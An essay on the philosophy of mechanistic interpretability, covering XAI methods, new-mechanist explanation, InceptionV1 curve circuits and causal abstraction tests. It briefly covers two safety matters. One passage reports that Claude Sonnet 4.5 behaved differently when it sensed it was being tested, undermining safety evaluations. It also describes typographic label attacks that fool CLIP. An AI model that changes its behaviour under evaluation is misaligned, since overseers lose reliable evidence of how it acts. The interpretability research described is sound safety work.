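# Mechanistic interpretability as mechanistic explanation: the philosophy of explaining AI systems by their internal workings

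## What a mechanistic explanation is, and how AI systems have been explained

Mechanistic interpretability is a field that explains trained neural networks by their internal causal workings. A neural network is a program made of many simple units (neurons) joined by weighted connections. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from other units and passes on a result. Researchers try to find out which internal parts produce a given behaviour and how those parts work together, much as a physiologist explains how the heart pumps blood.

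Philosophers of science call this form of explanation "mechanistic", and they developed an account of it for cells and brains well before anyone applied it to AI. Some of them now argue that the account also fits neural networks. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) hold that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms.

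### Why a readable network is still opaque

Suppose a bank uses a network to turn an applicant's income, date of birth, address and so on into a risk score. The bank's engineers can print out every weight in the network. Before training, they chose the number of layers, the number of units in each, how the units connect, and the learning algorithm, but an automated procedure then adjusted the weights until the scores for earlier borrowers fitted their recorded outcomes. Nobody decided what any particular group of units would do, so the engineers have to discover afterwards how the work is divided among the units.

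Engineers can learn only so much about a network's behaviour from reading its weights. Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that the weights interact nonlinearly, so there is often no way to tell in advance whether changing one will alter the system's behaviour drastically or not at all. He also imagines that the loan network has learned to combine its inputs into categories that roughly match character traits. An applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might look ordinary to a bank employee but receive a high risk score because the network places them in a category close to "foolhardy". An engineer who wants to correct this needs to know about the category, which need not correspond to any individual weight.

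The standard philosophical account of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in 2009. He called a process opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Kästner and Crook take these elements to be any robust patterns that underlie the system's behaviour and matter to what the agent wants to know. Opacity therefore depends on the person and their purpose, so the same network can be transparent to one person and opaque to another.

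Zednik goes through the people around the loan system to show how much their needs differ:

- A teller has to know that the date of birth goes in as year, month, day.
- A back-office employee has to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.
- The applicant wants to know which facts about their life counted against them.
- A regulator wants to know whether the system has come to associate a foreign birthplace with risk.
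- The engineer needs the internal variables that lead from input to output.

Only the engineer has to look inside.

The weak point of the definition is the word "relevant". *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) raises a version of the frame problem from the philosophy of AI, which is that it is never clear in advance which pieces of knowledge will matter. This problem is more serious for some purposes than for others. The teller's list of relevant knowledge is short and known, but the engineer can't complete such a list in advance, because the foolhardy category would appear on it only after someone had found it.

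### One refused loan, explained twice

Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for producing explanatory information about opaque systems. Two of its best-known methods can be illustrated with one applicant, who has an income of £30,000 and whom the bank has refused.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The method first describes the applicant by a few components a person can understand, such as "low income" or "short time at this address". It then generates thousands of variants of the applicant by switching components off at random, runs the network on each variant and records the score. Finally it fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to variants that resemble the real applicant. In symbols, the explanation of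 input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is a candidate from the class $G$ of simple models, $z$ is a variant and $z'$ its on/off description. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises models with too many components. For the refused applicant the result might be that low income raises the risk score by 0.30, a short time at the address raises it by 0.08, and a clean repayment record lowers it by 0.12 (the numbers are invented).

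Such a list can be very useful for finding flaws that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them from the atheism group.

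Ribeiro and colleagues state most of the method's limits. The surrogate approximates the network near one input and may be wrong elsewhere. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to that input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They consider the method fairly robust to noise from the random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling introduces uncertainty users should not overlook.

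The second method, counterfactual explanation, needs no surrogate. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling the applicant that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. In general, the explanation has the form that the system returned score $p$ because certain variables had values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and would have returned $p'$ if they had had values $v_1', v_2', \ldots$ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is the smallest one that flips the decision, which Wachter and colleagues describe as the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals. They add that several nearby alternatives may be more helpful than the smallest change, since that change could involve something the applicant cannot alter, such as their age. The applicant learns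 what to do next, or what to contest, without the bank revealing its algorithm.

Both methods use the network's outputs for altered inputs, so the applicant learns more from them than from a correlation in the bank's records. But neither uses information about what happens between input and output. Suppose two networks gave the same score to every possible applicant, one by using a "foolhardy" category and the other in a quite different way. The same counterfactuals would be true of both, and LIME, run on the same samples, would produce the same list. The difference between the networks hardly matters to the applicant, but it is what the engineer wants to understand.

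### From laws to mechanisms

Philosophers of science became similarly dissatisfied with the deductive-nomological model, their dominant account of explanation for much of the twentieth century. On this model, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a general law and the starting conditions. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein recalls the counterexamples that led philosophers to reject it. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. A man who takes birth-control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it generally does so only repeats what needs explaining.

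The same objection applies in established sciences. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, give the example of the last phase of respiration, in which cells produce at most three molecules of ATP (the cell's energy carrier) for each unit of oxygen they consume. Even if biologists called this a law, it would only describe the phenomenon. The explanation is that the process that makes ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends with the formation of water. Statistical correlations don't explain phenomena either. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm very well but doesn't explain why the storm occurs.

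The movement that replaced laws with mechanisms is called the new mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), its strands began to come together in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, who modelled scientific discovery on reverse engineering, in which one splits a capacity into sub-functions (decomposition) and then finds the parts that carry them out (localisation). In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver gave the most quoted definition of mechanisms, as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Bechtel and Abrahamsen instead describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

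The heart, Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example, has all three ingredients. Its parts include four chambers and four valves. The chambers contract and relax, and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards. The organisation is partly spatial, since each valve must sit between the right two spaces, and partly temporal, since the contractions must come in the right order and at the right moment. The heart would not pump if the same chambers and valves were connected differently, or if the chambers all contracted at once.

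The definitions differ over whether a mechanism must work regularly and whether it must serve a function. Many authors have settled on a minimal version, which requires only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Hochstein stresses that this is far from the older picture of a mechanism as a clock. The parts don't need sharp boundaries or a purpose given by a designer, and they can be spread out through the system, which matters a great deal for neural networks.

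A part of a mechanism can also be a mechanism itself. The heart, for example, is part of the circulatory system and has parts of its own. The diagram that Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) made standard shows a system doing something at the top and its parts and their activities below, and each part can be broken down in the same way.

New mechanists disagree about what, strictly speaking, explains a phenomenon. On the ontic view, the mechanism in the world does. On this view, a cut brake line explains a crash, whatever anyone says about it. On the epistemic view, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen defend, people explain things with models and diagrams, and only these can be right or wrong. Defenders of the ontic view reply that a model is right or wrong only because of the mechanism it describes. For most practical purposes, the two camps would accept the same explanations.

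Wesley Salmon distinguished *etiological* explanation, which traces the causes that led to an event, from *constitutive* explanation, which shows how a system's parts and their organisation make up one of its capacities. A blocked artery may explain why a heart stopped, but not how hearts pump. An etiological explanation of the bank's network would describe how the records of past borrowers and the training procedure led it to score people as it does. A constitutive explanation would describe how the network's parts now turn income and address into a score. Mechanistic interpretability mainly aims at constitutive explanation.

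### The parts of a network

Researchers often treat *features* as the parts of a neural network's mechanism, because many individual neurons, the obvious candidates, respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input) rather than as a single neuron. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Evidence about a represented property is not automatically evidence about the internal thing that represents it, or vice versa, but the literature uses "feature" for both, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

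A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network used to find features in a larger one. It is trained to rewrite the larger network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The method assumes that features add linearly and that only a few are active at once, so researchers still need to check its output against what the larger network does.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network whose parts together carry out a function. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph $G = (V, E)$ of units and weighted connections, and a circuit as $C = (V_C, E_C)$ with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. Induction heads are a well-known example in language models. Given the text "ABABA", one component searches for an earlier "A" and another attends to what followed it, which helps the model predict "B".

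An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see what changes as a result. Zednik discusses two studies that show why interventions matter. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied how certain networks evaluate nested sums such as (5-((2-3)+7)). A network that works out the inner bracket first should hold the value -1 after reading the "3", whereas one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained secondary networks to read such values off the internal activations, and the readings fitted the running total better. This evidence is suggestive but correlational, because a value can be readable from the activations without the network using it. Bau and colleagues (2018) intervened on networks that generate pictures of churches. When they switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures while the image quality held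 up, which is direct evidence that the units help to produce the trees.

### A contested name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Those methods were meeting growing scepticism at the time. The term spread quickly and its meaning loosened once the work moved from images to language models, where an older research community was already studying the insides of networks.

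Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses:

| Use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew up around the Circuits articles and AI safety |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research |

One popular guide to the field counted a technique for intervening on activations as mechanistic but not the paper it credited for the technique. Some researchers would tighten the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. Explanations based on induction heads would not meet this requirement because they don't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

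Even the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" differs slightly from the philosophers' sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to causal modelling, where a mechanism is defined as a function from some variables to others, without reference to organised parts. Williams and colleagues nevertheless argue that the field aims for mechanistic explanation in the new mechanists' sense. They apply the label to older work with the same aim, whichever community produced it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

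## Kästner and Crook's case for studying AI systems as biologists study organisms

Kästner and Crook start from the way explainable AI organises its work. Researchers develop many methods, identify situations in which someone needs an explanation, and match one to the other. Kästner and Crook call this strategy "divide and conquer" and agree that it works well for the purposes that LIME and counterfactual explanations serve. Their argument that it isn't enough runs roughly as follows:

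1. Classic XAI matches single methods to single contexts.
2. To use a complex AI system safely where the stakes are high, people need to know how it will behave on inputs unlike any they have tested.
3. Such knowledge requires an understanding of the trained system's functional organisation: which parts it has, what each does and how they work together.
4. Single methods don't provide this understanding, and neither does a collection of their separate results.
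5. A coordinated programme of discovery, of the kind biologists use, can provide it.

Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should pursue mechanistic interpretability for sufficiently complex systems, and that XAI theorists should include it in their accounts of the field.

Kästner and Crook argue that testing alone is not enough because there are far too many possible inputs to cover. They also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene in its operation. It is their own inference that this requires knowledge of the system's internals.

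### An apple labelled "phone"

Their main example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied a given picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. A method that highlights influential pixels would pick out the label but wouldn't explain why the written word affects the classification more than the fruit does.

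OpenAI found the explanation in CLIP's neurons, many of which respond to one idea in several forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that written labels will mislead the model, including labels nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport's weapon-detection system had the same weakness.

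The case is good evidence that knowledge of a system's internals can help predict how it will respond to new inputs. It is weaker evidence that safety requires knowledge of the whole system, since understanding a few neurons was enough to predict the trick with labels while much of CLIP remained unexplained. For example, OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no "San Francisco" neuron, and the recognition didn't seem to break down into concepts like "California" and "city".

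Kästner and Crook nevertheless want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. This standard is stricter than the one XAI researchers use when they call a method "global". For example, a bank could plot how its model's average risk score changes as income rises and everything else varies as usual. The plot is global because it concerns the whole model rather than one applicant, but it doesn't show how the model works internally. Kästner and Crook grant that an ideal global method could produce a holistic explanation, but they think no existing method comes close.

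Kästner and Crook think mechanistic interpretability is distinguished by its research strategy and doesn't need special methods. Researchers look for patterns in the system, propose what the parts do, check the proposals with several instruments and revise them. Neuroscientists combine EEG with other tools because it measures electrical potentials but can't reveal the brain's anatomy, and Kästner and Crook want researchers to combine tools in the same way when studying neural networks. Their definition is broad enough to include representation engineering, which searches a model's activations for high-level concepts, although the researchers who proposed it present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

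Kästner and Crook also want classic XAI to continue. Mechanistic research takes a lot of time, money and skill, so it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. A single XAI method can also serve as one instrument in a larger mechanistic investigation, and a newly discovered part of a system can suggest a better XAI method.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Kästner and Crook take their case study from the Circuits articles in the online journal *Distill*. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that researchers treat a network somewhat like an organism, as an object about which they can make falsifiable claims. Their favourite example was a family of ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which small grids of weights slide across the image and compute a value at each position.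 The investigation of these neurons had five main parts.

In feature visualisation, the researchers repeatedly adjusted an image to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the procedure always produced pictures of curves for the ten neurons, even when it rewarded variety. This is causal evidence, because the procedure adds only what increases the neuron's response.

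The team sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families by what they respond to, such as colour contrasts, lines, curves or edges at a particular angle (detected by neurons called Gabor filters). The ten curve neurons were variants of one another, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the response of the neuron tuned to the next orientation grew.

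Photographs gave similar results. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a particular curve neuron had responded to them, and the labels matched the strong responses well. Many of the images with the strongest responses showed clocks, so the researchers checked whether the neuron was detecting clocks rather than curves. They traced which parts of each image had contributed to the response and found that these were the curves.

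Next they traced the connections backwards, layer by layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve neuron to a neuron in layer 3b with the same orientation. The large positive weights in this grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one has detected short pieces of curve all along an arc. Early neurons with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The circuit combines edges into rough lines, those into lines and small curves, and these into full curves. It spans five early layers and more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe it because the same arrangement recurs in rotated form for each orientation.

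The photographs did not rule out the possibility that the neurons respond to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general. To test this, the team drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, radius, fill and colour. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and fill and colour made little difference. Sharp angles activated the neurons less, but activation increased as the researchers rounded the corner. The neurons were also fragile, in that barely perceptible changes to a curve could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

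Finally, the researchers rebuilt the circuit by setting the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the algorithm rather than copying the trained values. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the two networks on artificial curves and found that the hand-made neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Kästner and Crook regard this last part as a "severe test", a term from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. The clock photographs are not a severe test, because a curve detector and a clock detector would both be expected to respond strongly to a clock. Rebuilding the circuit is a much more demanding test, because most ways of setting 50,000 weights don't produce a curve detector,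 so a seriously mistaken account would very probably have led to a network that behaved differently.

But the rebuilding tests some claims more severely than others. It strongly supports the claim that the algorithm the researchers described is sufficient to produce these responses to curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because two different circuits could have the same responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes mostly from the trained weights, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. The hand-made circuit also lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture, so the account left out whatever produces that robustness. Kästner and Crook suggest that causal abstraction, which tests a proposed mechanism through systematic interventions, may also provide severe tests.

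### From one circuit to the whole system

Kästner and Crook say that the *Distill* work makes the first five layers of InceptionV1 intelligible, and they treat it as proof in principle that researchers can characterise a complex network in fine detail. This seems somewhat generous. The team did sort the 1,056 neurons of these layers into families, but described many of the families as categories of convenience and gave many neurons only a few minutes' attention. The ten curve neurons took months, although the researchers had expected to need a week. (In fairness, they also say that they understood the basics at first glance.)

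Even their account of the curve family was incomplete. The neurons in layer 3b did not cover the full range of orientations, and the original study only partly explained the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill such gaps and that researchers had missed by looking at one neuron at a time.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged the trade-off. They could make rigorous claims about circuits because circuits are small, and they hoped that, with enough effort, claims about a whole model could be broken down into claims about circuits. This has not happened for current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the one behaviour it is meant to explain, which is only part of what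 the model does. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token (a word or part of a word), and researchers still struggle to summarise the computation behind a long answer. The finer-grained methods can also need more computing power than is practical for the largest models. Barez and colleagues agree with advocates of complete understanding that current tools fall far short of the coverage it would require.

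Researchers have shown that coordinated discovery can explain small parts of a network in depth, but not yet that it can explain a large one holistically. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. They found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and then observed how it behaved. Barez and colleagues point out that this was useful for safety even though it didn't fully explain the mechanism.

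It is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. A behavioural test can only show that it has one, and the same is true of a partial map of the model's internals, since the capability may lie in the unmapped part. The demand for a holistic explanation is most convincing when the aim is to rule a capability out, which is also when gaps in coverage matter most. More generally, Barez and colleagues think the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

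### Six objections and the replies

Kästner and Crook anticipate six objections, two of them about scale and cost. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. They answer that researchers look for patterns, each of which may involve many parameters and recur many times, as the rotated curve neurons do. Researchers can also automate some of the work, and for some purposes a fairly abstract description is enough.

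The other practical worry is that companies will build new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook expect findings to transfer from one model to another. They appeal to Cao and Yamins's "contravariance principle", which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should have similar functional organisation. They add that the slowness of explanation could be an advantage, because if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before companies used AI in high-stakes settings, political institutions would have more time to react.

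The evidence for transfer between models is mixed. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other image models, but called their evidence for universal features anecdotal. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted some techniques to quite different architectures with varying success, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. Transfer seems likely enough for simple visual features, but much less certain for the language model behaviours that matter for safety.

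Another objection is that people may lack the concepts to describe what researchers find inside a network. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists form new concepts all the time, and that the *Distill* team borrowed the notion of a recurring "motif" from systems biology. The team also found parts it had not expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, which seems to help the network find the boundary between an object and a blurred background. People had no existing concept for this, but it is easy to grasp once explained. One such success doesn't show that the rest of a network will be equally intelligible, an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "explanatory optimism". Barez and colleagues note recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description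 in ordinary language.

A network may also have no parts with distinct roles, because each function is spread across many neurons that also do other things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a researcher has to disentangle twenty-five possible relations from a single connection. Kästner and Crook reply that a mechanism's parts needn't be neurons and may be distributed. They think that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers can only find out how decomposable a network is by trying to decompose it. This reasonably defends the research programme, but some important systems may turn out to be only slightly decomposable.

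Neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work, so a critic may doubt that their strategies will succeed with AI. Kästner and Crook think AI is the easier case, because its developers know the architecture, the training data and every weight, can perform any experiment with full precision, and can design systems to be easier to study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a later attempt at such a design, in which researchers trained language models so that most of their weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections. They found compact circuits that they could understand in full. But they have yet to extend the approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, so it doesn't yet help with the systems people use.

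A critic may say that knowing a system's internals won't help predict how it behaves in society, which is what matters in practice. Kästner and Crook largely concede this. They say only that mechanistic knowledge generalises better than the results of single XAI methods, and that the ability to intervene on a system may help people control it after deployment. Even these claims need some qualification, because the tools that researchers build from such knowledge can be fragile. Barez and colleagues report that monitoring and steering methods may work well on familiar kinds of input and much worse on others.

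### Are neural networks mechanisms at all?

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, draws on Kästner and Crook and defends a similar position. On this account, researchers explain a network by decomposition and localisation and, where possible, by recomposition (rebuilding the capacity from the parts). Rabiza illustrates the strategy with work on image recognition and language, both in this version and in the 2026 revision.

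In the language example, Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to decompose one layer of a small language model. The layer had 512 neurons, from which they extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers could also get a coarser or finer description of the same layer by choosing how many features to extract. The study strengthens the reply that distributed parts are still parts, but it doesn't settle the matter, since Barez and colleagues warn that many features extracted this way may play no causal role in the model.

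Rabiza also discusses an objection that Kästner and Crook don't list. Craver and other strict mechanists hold that a complete mechanistic explanation must specify all the relevant parts and activities, including the structures that implement them. But a neural network is usually an abstract specification that a computer implements as operations on large arrays of numbers. Except on some specialised hardware, no part of the chip corresponds to a particular neuron. A critic could conclude that a network is mathematics rather than a mechanism.

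Rabiza gives two answers. The first is that an account of a network's functions can serve as a "mechanism sketch", Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver's term for an explanation that leaves out some structural details. The functions still constrain the hardware, which must reliably distinguish the states that the computation uses. The missing details seldom matter for explaining a decision, though they can when speed is critical, as in a self-driving car. The second is that networks are "functional mechanisms", whose parts have functions that do not depend on a particular physical medium. Piccinini applies this idea even to Turing machines that nobody has built. On his account, the tape stores letters, the processing device reads and writes them, and the organised activity of the tape and device explains the computation.

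These answers don't show that a network is a mechanism in the strictest sense, and Rabiza doesn't claim they do. Rabiza concludes that researchers can learn a great deal by treating networks as if they were mechanisms. The "as if" may be unnecessary under the minimal definition that many new mechanists now accept, because switching off a group of neurons in a running network changes both the computer's physical state and the output.

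## Testing a proposed mechanism with causal abstraction

Switching off a group of neurons can show that a network depends on them, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of how to severely test claims about what neurons compute. The researcher writes the proposed mechanism as a small causal model, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the model predicts. These experiments take place inside the trained network, so unlike the hand-made curve circuit, they can provide evidence that the network itself uses the proposed algorithm.

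### From interventions to a definition

The theory starts from interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. As Millière and Buckner (2024) summarise it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. For example, barometers don't cause storms, because moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

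Judea Pearl and others put this idea into mathematical form. A causal model consists of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. A neural network has this form: its neurons are the variables, and its weights help determine the functions.

In a sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. But researchers lack a simpler model that people can understand and that is still faithful to the network. The journal version of the paper (2025) defines how the simpler model must relate to the network.

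Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the simpler, high-level model. An *alignment* assigns a group of neurons $\Pi_X$ to each high-level variable $X$. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. For each group, a function $\pi_X$ translates the state of its neurons into a value of $X$. Together these functions translate states of the network into states of the simple model (call this translation $\tau$) and interventions on whole groups into interventions on high-level variables (call this $\omega$). $H$ is a *constructive abstraction* of $L$ if, for every such intervention $i$,

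$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take when the model runs. In other words, the researcher gets the same result by intervening on the network and translating the outcome as by translating the intervention and running the simple model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. A network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For the first pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, one neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ and another computes $x_2 - x_1$, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. When the two objects match, both neurons output zero. When they differ, exactly one neuron's output is positive. A zero from one neuron therefore doesn't settle whether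 the objects match, but the two neurons together encode the variable "the first pair matches".

In the new mechanists' terms, the high-level model decomposes the capacity into steps and the alignment localises each step in the network.

### A network that adds three numbers

Here is an invented example. A network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher suspects that it first computes $S = a + b$, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds $c$. The researcher can test this with an *interchange intervention*:

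1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the S neurons. If the hypothesis is right, they carry the value 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the S neurons with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the output with the prediction of the high-level model, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

The output will still be 6 if the S neurons play no part in the sum, and it will be 15 if they already carry the complete total.

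An output of 12 fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out the alternatives. The swap would also give 12 if the neurons carried $a + c$ (10 + 2) or $b + c$ (11 + 1). All three hypotheses predict 12 because each source number is three more than the corresponding base number. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the other two predict 15. The severity of the test therefore depends on which swaps the researcher chooses.

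Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share that come out as predicted:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_L^{(n)} = y_H^{(n)}\,\right]$$

Here $y_L^{(n)}$ is the network's output after swap $n$, $y_H^{(n)}$ is the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. If 930 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted sum, the accuracy is 93%. Geiger and colleagues introduce graded measures like this one because a yes-or-no test of exact abstraction is often too coarse in practice.

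Trained networks rarely store their variables in separate groups of neurons. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two neurons store two variables along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron holds a mixture of both variables, so swapping one neuron's value would transfer part of each. Transferring only one variable requires rotating the coordinates so they are aligned with the variables, swapping the value along one of the new axes, and rotating back.

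In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* learns one by adjusting the rotation until as many swaps as possible have the result the hypothesis predicts. Researchers used it to show that a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects implements the obvious algorithm, judging each pair and then comparing the judgements. They had been unable to show this using groups of individual neurons. But the search optimises the same score that the researcher later reports as evidence, so it is important to limit what the search can do.

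### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens without such a limit. They allowed the *alignment map*, which re-describes the network's activations before the swap, to be any reversible function instead of just a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

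- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that copy values arising from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use. Roughly, it holds because the activations in each layer identify the input. From them, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would have stored and then select activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation. If the adding network met the assumptions, it would pass as computing $a + b$ first under one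 map and $b + c$ first under another.

The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a small network with random, untrained weights.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned it almost perfectly with untrained models of every size tested. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with trained models too small to have learned the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the practical problem is wider than the theorem. (It isn't unlimited, though. On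 the task with pairs, a hypothesis that the network simply stores the first object scored about 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.)

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score under a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the score under an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, so the test can reject a correct hypothesis if the encoding is non-linear.

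The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Their dilemma is that they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

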